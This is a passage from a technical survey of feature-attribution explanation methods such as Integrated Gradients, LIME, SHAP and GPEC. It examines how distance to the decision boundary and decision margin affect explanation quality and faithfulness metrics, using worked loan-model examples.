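As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose finding the boundary first. Their boundary-based saliency map takes the gradient at the closest input that the model classifies differently. Their boundary-based version of Integrated Gradients uses that input as the reference, so it averages the gradient over the regions between the boundary and the original input. For the clear applicant above, the boundary-based map is (3, 0), and boundary-based Integrated Gradients credits all 3 points of the score to payment history. Ordinary Integrated Gradients with a reference of (0, 0) would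 credit 2.4 points to payment history and 0.6 to income.

Finding the exact closest point is intractable for large ReLU networks. Wang and colleagues therefore run several adversarial attacks, which are searches for a small change that alters the model's answer, and keep the closest result.

Related work also supports using references near the boundary. In a synthetic experiment on brain scans in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), attribution quality fell as the reference moved gradually from a counterfactual scan to an all-zero image. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes a network, trained on a simple two-feature dataset, whose output was nearly constant except at the boundary. Inputs far from the boundary should all have received equally high attributions, but ordinary Integrated Gradients gave some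 of them quite different ones.

Robust training, which teaches a model to keep its answer when an attacker changes the input slightly, can reduce the need for a separate search. Wang and colleagues argue that it makes the boundaries smoother. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the distance between the ordinary gradient and the boundary-based map was 8.48 for a standard network and 0.41 for one of the robust networks. For Integrated Gradients and its boundary-based version, the distance fell from 17.07 to 0.69. These figures may overstate the improvement, because robust training may make gradients smaller, and the distance between two vectors shrinks when both become shorter.

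Wang and colleagues compared the quality of the explanations by measuring how much of each attribution fell inside a box around the object in the photograph. On the standard network, the share was 54 percent for the boundary-based integral and 50 percent for ordinary Integrated Gradients. On the robust network, the shares were 74 and 65 percent. This measure is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation should highlight the water, which is mostly outside the box. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes are an imperfect standard.

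### When a surrogate misses the boundary

The surrogate, the simple model that LIME fits, can miss the boundary too. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) examined the standard LIME software, which draws altered inputs from across the whole range of the data and then gives more weight to those near the input being explained.

One test used a random forest trained to separate two classes of points shaped like interlocking crescents. For three inputs in different places, LIME's linear models implied boundaries with similar slopes, even though the forest's real boundary ran in a different direction near each input. The linear models had mostly picked up the overall shape of the boundary.

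Sampling more narrowly can fail when the input is far from the boundary, because the model may give every nearby sample the same answer, so the samples don't show where the answer changes. The choice of sampling radius can even reverse an explanation. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted linear surrogates around a single input at several radii. One feature's coefficient was positive at the widest radius and negative at the narrower ones.

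Laugel and colleagues center the sampling on the boundary instead. Their method searches a growing sphere around the input until it finds a point that the model classifies differently. It then fits the surrogate to samples drawn around that point, which include both classes.

To test it, they drew new points from a small sphere around the original input and used AUC to measure how well the surrogate separated the model's two classes there. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They also tested a version of LIME that puts more of the weight near the input.

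| Dataset | LIME | LIME, narrower weighting | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Popularity of online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrower weighting helped little on these datasets, even though Laugel and colleagues tuned it for each one. On the crescents, however, it scored 0.96, close to the 0.97 for sampling at the boundary and well above the 0.89 for ordinary LIME.

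These results concern the model's decisions, because the test uses only its predicted classes. They don't show whether LIME gets worse farther from the boundary, because AUC requires both classes and is undefined when the test sphere doesn't reach the boundary. Laugel and colleagues list a radius too small to reach it as an unsolved problem. On the crescents, LIME did worst where the nearby boundary differed from the overall one, which depends more on the boundary's shape than on the input's distance from it.

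Distance matters more to the argument in *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with many points around the input, uses an adversarial attack to push each one just across the boundary, and then pushes it just back. The surrogate learns from the resulting pairs, which closely bracket the boundary. Versions of this method had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations of six datasets and three kinds of neural network. *ExpProof* (2025) also reports consistently higher fidelity for BorderLIME, a boundary-based variant, than for standard LIME.

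High fidelity doesn't guarantee that a surrogate uses the same features as the model it explains. Potyka and colleagues imagine a credit model that gives a low score to everyone in a particular ethnic group, most of whose members have low incomes. A surrogate that used only income could closely match this model's scores, and its explanation would hide the discrimination.

### A turning point that looks like a threshold

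Potyka and colleagues define faithfulness for explanations of the score without mentioning the boundary. If an explanation gives a feature a positive number, raising the feature must raise the model's probability and lowering it must lower the probability, for all changes smaller than some size $\varepsilon$. A negative number requires the reverse. They prove that the gradient satisfies this definition at every input of any differentiable classifier, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough. They also prove that no faithful method can give a feature the opposite sign from the gradient.

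How small $\varepsilon$ has to be depends on the input. Their example is a detector that flags unusual values of a single feature $x$:

$$C(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x^2}}, \qquad \text{flag if } C(x) > 0.7.$$

Suppose $x$ is −0.5. Raising $x$ lowers the probability until $x$ reaches 0, after which the probability climbs, returning to its starting value when $x$ reaches 0.5. A negative attribution is therefore faithful for changes smaller than 1. In general the limit is $2|x|$, which shrinks to 0 as $x$ approaches 0. At 0, a change in either direction raises the probability, so neither a positive nor a negative attribution is faithful.

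The function turns at its critical point, 0, which is not on the decision boundary. Setting $C(x) = 0.7$, the detector's threshold, gives $x^2 = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.847$, so the boundary is at $|x| \approx 0.92$. The function's behavior at 0 therefore doesn't prove that explanations break down at the boundary.

| $x$ | Probability | Margin (log-odds) | Limit on $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
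| 0 | 0.500 | 0.85 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.502 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.562 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| −0.92 | 0.700 | 0.00 | 1.84 |
| −2 | 0.982 | 3.15 | 4.0 |

Among the inputs that the detector doesn't flag, the one with the largest margin is the hardest to explain. An input on the threshold isn't especially hard. But if the operating threshold were 0.5, the turning point would lie on the boundary, and the same function would seem to show that close decisions are the hardest to explain. Sorting the inputs by confidence would give that impression even with the threshold at 0.7, because the model is least confident at $x = 0$.

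### Winding boundaries

Training may put many of a network's bends near the decision boundary. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) estimates how densely linear regions are packed around an input by counting the units that switch on or off within a small neighborhood of it. When training continued long after the networks had fitted their training data, the regions moved away from the training examples and crowded around the boundary. The score became smoother around the examples and less smooth near the boundary.

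In the bound that Wang and colleagues prove, $\lambda$ may therefore be largest where the distance to the boundary is smallest, so closeness alone doesn't guarantee a good explanation. But the crowding may not be universal. Humayun and colleagues report that the late gains in accuracy and robustness that accompany it don't appear in networks with batch normalization, a common way of rescaling signals between layers.

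*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* introduces GPEC, a method that gives each attribution an uncertainty based on the complexity of the nearby decision boundary. The motivating example is a diagnosis based on cholesterol and sodium intake. Two similar patients get the same diagnosis but are near different bends in the boundary, so the gradient ranks cholesterol first for one patient and sodium first for the other.

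GPEC starts by sampling points on the boundary and estimating the distance $d$ between each pair along the boundary itself. It converts this distance into a similarity, which is $e^{-d}$ at the default setting. Two points that are 1 unit apart on a straight boundary have a similarity of 0.37. If the boundary winds so much that the route between them is 3 units long, their similarity is only 0.05. The similarity of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is then a weighted average over pairs of boundary points,

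$$k(x,x') = \sum_{m,\,m'} q_x(m)\,q_{x'}(m')\,e^{-d(m,m')},$$

where the weights $q_x(m)$ add up to 1 and are largest for the boundary points nearest to $x$.

The last step is Gaussian process regression, which predicts a new input's attributions from those of similar inputs and gives a variance for the prediction. Where the boundary winds, even neighboring inputs have low similarity, so their attributions help little in predicting the new input's attributions, and the variance is high. GPEC can also add the explanation method's own sampling noise to this variance.

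Where the boundary is straight, the variance can be low even at a zero margin. The variance also rises when an input is far from those whose attributions are known, so a high variance doesn't always come from the boundary.

On a German credit dataset, making decision trees simpler by increasing the penalty on their size lowered GPEC's average uncertainty from 2.665 to 0.250. On census data it fell from 1.573 to 1.158. For a larger network trained on small photographs, a different penalty barely changed it (0.029 to 0.028). So GPEC responds to complexity, at least in the smaller models, but this doesn't show that the uncertain attributions are unfaithful. In the example of the two patients, each gradient can correctly describe the score at its own input. The danger is that a doctor would apply one patient's explanation to the other, or keep using it for the same patient after a modest change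 in diet.

### Where the geometry predicts worse explanations

These arguments lead to different predictions for methods that describe the model only in a small area around the input.

| Shape of the model | Explaining the score | Explaining the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Distance makes no difference | Distance makes no difference |
| Smooth boundary, with bends in the score farther away | Worse near the bends, so often worse far from the boundary | Worse far from the boundary |
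| Winding boundary, with many bends close to it | Worse near the boundary | Can be poor at any distance |

Clear decisions are often harder to explain than close ones, contrary to the usual worry, because the model's behavior has more room to change between the input and the boundary, and a local method doesn't detect that change. Close decisions become difficult when the boundary is winding, because an explanation that is correct for one small change to the input may be wrong for a slightly larger one.

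Distance to the boundary is also different from margin. Wang et al. and Laugel et al. measure how far an input would have to move to reach the boundary. In a linear model, this distance is the margin in log-odds divided by the length of $w$, so distance and margin rank inputs in the same order. In a network they may not. Suppose two inputs both have a margin of 1. The boundary is about half a unit away from the first if its log-odds change by 2 per unit of distance, and about ten units away from the second if its log-odds change by 0.1. A study that sorts inputs by margin will put both in the same group, although the geometric argument implies different results for them.

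The usual tests of faithfulness would probably not detect the failures that Wang and colleagues and Laugel and colleagues describe. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure changes in the model's probability, so they mainly test explanations of the score. In the example with $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, SHAP would do well on a test that removed the top-ranked feature and measured the fall in the score, because it ranks $A_3$ first and removing $A_3$ takes the score from 22 to 2. Removing either of the others would leave a score of 11. Ranking $A_3$ first would give SHAP no advantage on a test that recorded only whether the decision changed.

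## Whether scores for close and clear decisions can be compared

A low faithfulness score on close decisions could mean that their explanations are bad, or that the measure gives close decisions low scores however good the explanations are. The invented loan model helps separate these possibilities because the five contributions listed for applicant A (who passes by 4.5 in log-odds) and applicant B (who passes by 0.5) are exact explanations. Both explanations would get the same score if scores were comparable across margins, but most of the measures in use give them different scores.

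### Falls in probability

Comprehensiveness usually measures how far the probability falls when researchers remove features. If $s$ is the log-odds, then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{ds} = \frac{e^{-s}}{(1+e^{-s})^2} = p(1-p).$$

A small change $\Delta$ in the log-odds therefore changes the probability by about $p(1-p)\Delta$. The multiplier $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$, 0.235 for B and 0.011 for A, so the same small drop in log-odds lowers B's probability about 22 times as much as A's.

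For larger changes, the multiplier does not stay constant, so it is safer to compute the probabilities before and after the change. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives an example in which two redundant cues support an answer and removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8. The second row below applies the same drop of 1.7 to an applicant who starts at the same log-odds as B.

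| Log-odds | Probability | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 to 2.8 | 0.989 to 0.943 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 to −1.2 | 0.622 to 0.231 | 0.391 |

The evidence lost is 1.7 in both rows, but the close decision gets a score more than eight times as high.

Close decisions don't always score higher, because which applicant's explanation looks more faithful depends on how many features the test removes. Removing only the largest positive contribution lowers the probability by 0.036 for A and 0.354 for B. Removing all five features takes both applicants to a probability of 0.5, a fall of 0.489 for A and 0.122 for B.

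It also affects what the average measures. Suppose 900 applicants are like A and 100 are like B, and the test removes only the top feature. The average fall is 0.068, and the 100 close decisions account for 52 percent of it. The average can therefore depend heavily on close decisions even when they are rare, although clear decisions account for more of it as the test removes more features.

Delaunay's example concerns decision models, language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Their top probability often exceeds 0.95, which can spoil the explanations as well as the scores. One model gave a probability of 0.987 that a patient with facial droop and slurred speech needed immediate care. Removing any single word changed that by less than 0.01. A method that ranked words by these changes put "glasses" and "arrived" in its top five.

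Taking the logarithm of the probability doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) scores comprehensiveness and sufficiency by changes in log-probability. The slope of log-probability with respect to the log-odds is $1-p$, which is still close to zero for a confident answer. In the table's two cases, the log-probability falls by 0.048 and 0.989, so the close decision scores about 21 times as high as the clear one, instead of eight times.

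### Decision flips

Another option is to ignore the size of the change and record only whether the decision changes. Edin and colleagues list such measures among the alternatives to AOPC.

Decisions near the threshold are much easier to flip. Removing payment history or income alone reverses B's approval, while reversing A's requires removing all five features. A flip test would therefore fail every explanation of A's approval, even the exact one, until the last feature is removed.

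For B, a worse explanation can do better on the test. The two largest contributions by absolute size are payment history (+1.5) and existing debt (−1.2). Removing both leaves a total of 0.2, and the lender still approves. Suppose a poor explanation instead names income (+0.9), the third-largest contribution, and recent credit applications (−0.2), the smallest. Removing those two leaves −0.2, and the lender refuses, so the poor explanation passes the test that the exact one fails.

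How often random removals reverse a decision depends strongly on its margin. As a rough calculation, suppose they shift the log-odds by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They would reverse 46 percent of decisions with a margin of 0.1, 31 percent at 0.5, and about three in a million at 4.5. An explanation method that reverses 50 percent of very close decisions has therefore done little better than random removal.

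Deleting most of a text can move a model towards its default answer, so close decisions on one side of the threshold may flip more often than equally close decisions on the other. Edin and colleagues suspect a related problem when researchers compare models, which is that a model's explanations look better if it relies on fewer features, because fewer removals are needed to change its answer.

### Shifts in log-odds

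Scoring by the shift in log-odds removes the $p(1-p)$ multiplier, since a change of 1.7 counts the same whatever the starting probability. But the exact explanations of A and B can still get very different scores. The table shows the effect of removing two features from each applicant, using two ways of deciding which contributions are largest.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B, ranked by absolute size | Applicant B, ranked by signed value |
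|---|---|---|---|
| Features removed | +1.5, +1.2 | +1.5, −1.2 | +1.5, +0.9 |
| Shift in log-odds | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Fall in probability | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.492 |

Ranking by absolute size gives shifts of 2.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The model used about as much evidence for B as for A, since the contributions, ignoring signs, add up to 4.3 for B and 4.5 for A. But B's decision is close because large contributions cancel, so removing one from each side barely changes the total. This won't happen with every close decision, since some are close because all their contributions are small.

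Edin and colleagues set the order of removal by signed value, which puts the strongest support for the decision first. Ranking this way raises B's shift to 2.4, close to A's. But the test then no longer checks whether the explanation correctly identified existing debt as the main reason against approval, which might be what a loan officer most wants to know in a close case.

The gap returns as the test removes more features. Once it has removed all of them, the shift equals the distance from the applicant to the reference, which is 4.5 for A and 0.5 for B regardless of the explanation. With signed ranking, the average shift over all five steps is 3.28 for A and 1.66 for B.

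Sufficiency has the opposite bias. In a model that only adds, the contributions a test removes for comprehensiveness are the ones it keeps for sufficiency, so in log-odds

$$\text{Comp}_k(x) + \text{Suff}_k(x) = s(x) - s(x'),$$

where $x'$ is the reference. The right-hand side is the same for every explanation. With ranking by absolute size, it splits into 2.7 and 1.8 for A and into 0.3 and 0.2 for B. High comprehensiveness is good and low sufficiency is good, so A's explanation looks better on the first measure and B's on the second, though both are exact. If a study found that comprehensiveness got worse and sufficiency got better on close decisions, arithmetic like this could explain the whole result.

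### What log-odds did in practice

Delaunay tested whether log-odds improve the explanations themselves by comparing SHAP applied to a model's probability with SHAP applied to its log-odds. The test used six decision models, 60 pairs of sentences and 40 invented medical notes.

On this natural text, the change made almost no difference. Each version of SHAP did slightly better on the scale it was built for, but neither difference was statistically significant. When Delaunay scored comprehensiveness by the fall in probability, SHAP on probabilities was ahead by 0.001 to 0.014, depending on the model. When the score was the shift in log-odds, SHAP on log-odds was ahead by about 1 percent.

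The scale mattered more for comparisons between models. With SHAP on probabilities, explanations for the model d1-3B scored higher on comprehensiveness than those for Laya-421M when it was measured in probability (0.521 to 0.507), but lower when it was measured in log-odds (3.35 to 3.82).

Delaunay then used rules for which the correct explanation was known. Each prompt told the model to label a medical note as urgent if it contained certain code words. Some rules required only one of the words, and others required both. Delaunay picked the five highest-ranked words, computed how much each pair interacted, and counted how often the result identified both the right words and the right kind of rule.

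| Rule | Interactions in probability | Interactions in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two words is enough | 0.877 | 0.975 |
| Any of three words is enough | 0.825 | 0.963 |
| Both words are needed | 1.000 | 0.911 |

When either word was enough, the probability was usually near 1 and removing one word barely lowered it, but the drop was visible in log-odds. When the rule needed both words, removing one lowered the probability to nearly 0, where log-odds magnify tiny differences. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 increases the log-odds by 2.3, more than the 1.7 in the earlier example. Delaunay limited this effect by treating any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, but attributes the worse result to noise near that limit.

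The benefit of log-odds may also depend on the type of model. An ordinary language model, asked for a one-token answer, gave equally extreme probabilities under the "either word" rules, but log-odds didn't help there.

These experiments did not group inputs by margin, but they suggest that log-odds are most useful for clear decisions with redundant evidence. When a decision is near an even chance and the removals are small, changes in probability and log-odds are nearly proportional, so switching between the two scales makes little difference. A removal that sends a close decision to a probability near 0 can still produce a large and noisy log-odds score.

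### Dividing by the achievable range

Another remedy is to ask how good the score could have been on the same input. Edin and colleagues show why this matters with two linear models that give the same output. One is the four-feature model whose exact explanation scored 0.75 for comprehensiveness. The other has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and its exact explanation scores 0.90, because one feature does most of the work and its removal comes first. Their normalized score is

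$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}},$$

where the limits come from the best and worst orders in which to remove the features. The exact explanation of either linear model then scores 1.

The same formula works well for the two loan applicants. The table shows the drop in probability, averaged over removing one to five features, with signed ranking.

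| Order of removal | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact explanation, also the highest possible | 0.265 | 0.365 |
| Average of all orders | 0.199 | 0.083 |
| Lowest possible | 0.147 | −0.174 |
| Exact explanation, normalized | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of all orders, normalized | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Before normalization, a random explanation of A's approval looks more than twice as good as a random explanation of B's. Afterwards the two score almost the same, and both exact explanations score 1. Under ranking by absolute size, B's exact explanation would still score only 0.70, because cancellation makes that order of removal a poor way to lower the probability.

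Normalization also magnifies small errors when the range is narrow. In this example, the range is 0.118 wide for A, the clear decision, and 0.539 wide for B. An error of 0.01 in the score is about 8 percent of A's range but only 2 percent of B's, so A's normalized score is noisier.

In real networks, the limits vary widely. On one set of short reviews, Edin and colleagues found an upper limit of around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. The limits also varied between inputs to the same model. They did not sort the inputs by margin, so we can't tell from their results how much of that variation comes from how close the decisions were.

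Edin and colleagues measured how similar rankings were before and after normalization, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The similarity was between 0.81 and 0.99 when they ranked explanation methods within a single model, but it fell as low as 0.25 when they ranked models. A bank comparing two methods on the same close decisions with the same model can therefore probably use raw scores. Comparing close decisions with clear ones is riskier because it is more like comparing models: the limits on the scores may differ between the groups.

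Finding the exact limits requires testing every order of removal, which is impossible for long texts. Edin and colleagues therefore use a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. For a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), the search took about ten minutes on one powerful processor, so a thousand such texts would take about a week. For one dataset of news articles, the search had to keep 200 times as many orders at each step as it did for the other datasets before the limits stopped changing.

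A cheaper option is to divide by the difference between the full input and an empty one. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) introduced this "null difference", and *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) uses a version with all the text masked out. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) gives a formula for sufficiency that simplifies to

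$$\text{NS} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\; p(x) - p(\text{selected features alone}))}{p(x) - p(\text{empty input})},$$

as long as the denominator is positive.

This can fail badly on close decisions. If the reference applicant stands in for the empty input, the denominator is 0.489 for A, 0.122 for B and 0.025 for an applicant with log-odds of 0.1. A stray change of 0.01 in the numerator then changes their scores by 0.02, 0.08 and 0.40 respectively. The problem arises when an input scores about the same as the empty input. This happens near the threshold if the empty input also scores near it, but it can happen elsewhere because the null difference depends on the balance of classes in the training data and on the model's calibration.

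### Random baselines on the same input

Another standard of comparison is random removal from the same input. For each of 30 sales series, *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) measures the gap between removing data points in the explanation's order and removing them in random order, then tests whether the average gap differs from zero.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't put the two loan applicants' scores on the same scale. Removing two random features lowers A's probability by 0.059 on average and B's by 0.065. Once we subtract these baselines, the exact explanations score 0.072 for A and 0.427 for B with signed ranking. The baselines are nearly equal, so subtracting them leaves most of the original gap.

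Counting wins works better. A has ten possible pairs of features, and the exact explanation's top pair beats the other nine. The same is true of B with signed ranking. The count is the same in probability and log-odds, because all the comparisons start from the same input and a larger fall on one scale is always a larger fall on the other. Counting wins therefore avoids the $p(1-p)$ problem without requiring a choice of scale, but cancellation can still distort the result. With ranking by absolute size, B's top pair beats only four of the other nine, so a win count would rate the exact explanation as slightly worse than chance.

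Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built a test of this kind for language models. For each input, they keep the 20 percent of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and replace or delete the rest. They then calculate how much of the original score survives:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{selected tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}.$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original answer. They repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size from the same input. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. They also compute an effect size, which is the explanation's lead over the random average in standard deviations, and a p-value:

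$$\text{p-value} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{51}.$$

In the worked example, a model scores a film review 0.78 for being positive. It scores the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone 0.72 and an empty input 0.50, so the two words retain 79 percent of the review's gain over the empty input. If that percentage is higher than those of 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92 percent. The p-value is then 5/51, or about 0.10, so even a high win rate on one input is fairly weak evidence.

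NSR has the same fragile denominator as the null difference. Basu and Chakraborty mainly report the win rate because it stays stable when the denominator is small. But the win rate could be backwards for some close decisions, because the denominator can be negative. If the full input scored 0.55 for the chosen answer and the empty input scored 0.60, the sets that preserved the answer best would get the lowest NSR, unless the software guarded against negative denominators.

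The test covered seven language models, four English datasets and two explanation methods, one based on attention and the other on gradients. When the unselected tokens were deleted, 18 of the 56 combinations had a win rate below 50 percent. A raw score would not have shown that these explanations did worse than random selection.

The results also depended on how they removed tokens. Besides deleting the unselected tokens, they tried replacing them with passages from other examples. The largest gap was 44 points, for attention-based explanations of the model Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The win rate there was 86.4 percent with deletion and 42.6 percent with replacement. The model Qwen had almost identical win rates on the same task (77.3 and 77.5 percent), and the median gap across attention-based results on short texts was only 1.7 points. On long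 film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate.

Comparing with random sets on the same input is supposed to cancel out the general damage that removal does to a text. The 44-point gap suggests that it doesn't always. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports a similar problem with image explanations, where the ranking of methods can change depending on what replaces the removed parts of the image.

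A model's reaction to inputs with words removed can be trained separately from its ordinary behavior. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. This worked because the selected words, the remaining words and the full text look different, so a model can treat each differently.

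Researchers comparing close and clear decisions should check whether the same difference appears under more than one kind of removal. This also applies to the feature-removal test of Mikriukov and colleagues. If close decisions scored 20 points lower with deletion but no lower with replacement, the gap might reflect how the model handles broken text near the threshold.

### Measures that disagree about the same explanation

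Which explanation scores best can depend on the measure, even on a single input, where margin can't distort the comparison. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and an input that scores 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, using the two highest-ranked features to compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Numbers given to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
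|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change an explanation predicts and the change that occurs. Here each change comes from removing a single feature, and the first explanation has an infidelity of zero. But it is the worst of the three on sufficiency, where the second is best, and on comprehensiveness, where the third is best. Removing the last two features separately lowers the score by only 2 and 1, but removing them together lowers it by 19, and a test on single features can't detect that interaction.

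Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures test different claims. The claim might be that an explanation predicts the effect of each change, names features that the output depends on, or names features that are enough to support that output. A finding that explanations are worse on close decisions applies to one of these claims and may not hold for the others.

Infidelity computed in log-odds has an advantage for comparisons by margin, because the exact explanations of A and B both score 0 without normalization. Their contributions correctly predict the effect of every removal. However, infidelity can't score a plain list of highlighted words, because the list doesn't predict a specific change. It also penalizes an error of 0.6 in one contribution equally for A and B, although 0.6 is more than B's whole margin.

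How serious an error is can depend on the margin even when the scores are comparable. Shanklin and colleagues describe a refused applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, though neither adds anything alone. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either problem named in the notice. If the applicant missed approval by 2, correcting any one of the four problems would be enough. If the applicant missed by 3.5, only correcting the credit history or the credit use would be enough on its own, and the notice would mention neither.

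## Attribution studies that find worse explanations on uncertain inputs

Two studies report that feature attributions get worse on inputs a model is uncertain about. Both mainly sort inputs by how much several models disagree, not by margin. Both measured several properties of the explanations, and the evidence of a decline is much stronger for stability than for faithfulness.

### Explanations that vary more

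In the earlier study, *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues trained ensembles of boosted trees and of small neural networks on three tabular datasets, covering income (the Adult census data), reoffending and breast cancer. The members of each ensemble differed only in their starting state and the subset of the data they learned from. The study measured an input's uncertainty as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities, and counted the input as uncertain if that variance was more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. For example, if the middle half of the variances ran from 0.001 to 0.005, the cutoff would be 0.011.

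They then compared five explanation methods on certain and uncertain inputs. Three were versions of SHAP: an exact calculation, a fast algorithm for trees (TreeSHAP) and a sampling approximation (KernelSHAP). The other two were Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which here averaged Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the input. Each cell below gives the Adult result for certain inputs, then for uncertain ones. Variances are in thousandths.

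| Method | Variance of attributions across models | Monotonicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.07, 0.39 | 0.88, 0.85 | 0.00, −0.01 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.08, 0.44 | 0.88, 0.85 | 0.00, −0.01 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.19, 0.81 | 0.89, 0.82 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20.00, 46.48 | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 20.35, 19.97 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.00, −0.02 |

The clearest change is in the variance of the attributions, which rose more than fivefold for exact Shapley values. Some of that rise follows from additivity, with a model's average prediction as the reference output. If two models both average 0.5 but give the same person 0.9 and 0.3, their attributions have to add up to 0.4 and −0.2, so they can't be the same list. In general, with $d$ features and an average prediction that is the same for every model,

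$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(\phi_i) \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}{d^2},$$

where the variances are across models. Choosing inputs on which the predictions disagree therefore guarantees some disagreement among the attributions.

This variance is also measured across explanations of different models. If one model relies on age and another on occupation, faithful explanations of the two should differ. The variance still matters in Shaikhina and colleagues' motivating case, where a data scientist at an insurer chooses among equally accurate models based on whose explanations look sensible. For a customer whose prediction is uncertain, the explanation may depend heavily on which model she looks at, but it can still be accurate about the model she chooses.

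Mikriukov and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the model fixed and adding noise to the input. They used four tabular datasets (Wine Quality, Dry Bean, Rice and Ecoli, which is about where proteins sit in a cell) and photographs of tomato leaves. Their estimate of epistemic uncertainty depended on the model:

- For a random forest, it was the variance across its 100 trees.
- For logistic regression, it was the variance across 20 versions trained on resampled data.
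- For neural networks, it was the variance across 50 runs with some units randomly switched off, a technique called MC Dropout.
- Two boosted-tree models had no estimate of their own, so a random forest trained on the same data stood in.

Their first analysis raised the noise in steps, averaged uncertainty and explanation stability over up to 100 inputs at each step, and correlated the two averages across the steps. The correlations were strongly negative in nearly all settings, and exactly −1 for the leaf photographs. This is weak evidence that uncertain inputs have less stable explanations, because noise both makes the model less sure and changes the explanation. The two averages would therefore move in opposite directions even if, at any one noise level, the uncertain inputs had explanations as stable as the rest.

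The second analysis deals with this by comparing individual inputs. Mikriukov and colleagues split the test inputs of the three larger tabular datasets into thirds by the forest's uncertainty and drew 50 inputs from each third. They ranked the features by absolute SHAP value before and after adding noise, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. τ is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so 1 means an unchanged ranking. On all three datasets and at all three noise levels, stability was highest in the low-uncertainty group, somewhat lower in the middle group and far lower in the high-uncertainty group.

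That is good evidence that SHAP rankings are less stable on inputs where the trees disagree, but it does not identify the cause. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* gives one explanation for unstable rankings, which is that small attributions lie close together, so slight fluctuations can reorder them.

### Withholding some explanations and paying more for others

Mikriukov and colleagues propose basing the amount of computing used for an explanation on the input's uncertainty. When every input needs an explanation, they would use a slower, more thorough method for uncertain inputs and a less compute-intensive one for the rest. When computing is limited, they would leave uncertain inputs unexplained.

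The possible saving is large because estimating uncertainty is usually much cheaper than explaining. If an uncertainty estimate takes $m$ runs of the model, an explanation takes $d$ runs, and a share $\nu$ of the inputs gets no explanation, the cost relative to explaining everything is

$$q = \frac{m}{d} + (1-\nu).$$

LIME with 5,000 altered copies per input needs 5 million model runs to explain 1,000 inputs. Estimating uncertainty with MC Dropout adds 50,000 runs, but skipping LIME on the most uncertain half of the inputs brings the total down to 2.55 million, or 51 percent of the original 5 million.

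To test the second version, they made noisy copies of up to 500 test inputs per dataset at ten noise levels. They called a SHAP explanation stable if its τ with the explanation of the clean input was at least 0.7. The table shows the results of withholding explanations for the half of the copies on which the forest was most uncertain. The shares for all explanations and for the withheld ones are calculated from their published precision and recall.

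| | Wine Quality | Dry Bean | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
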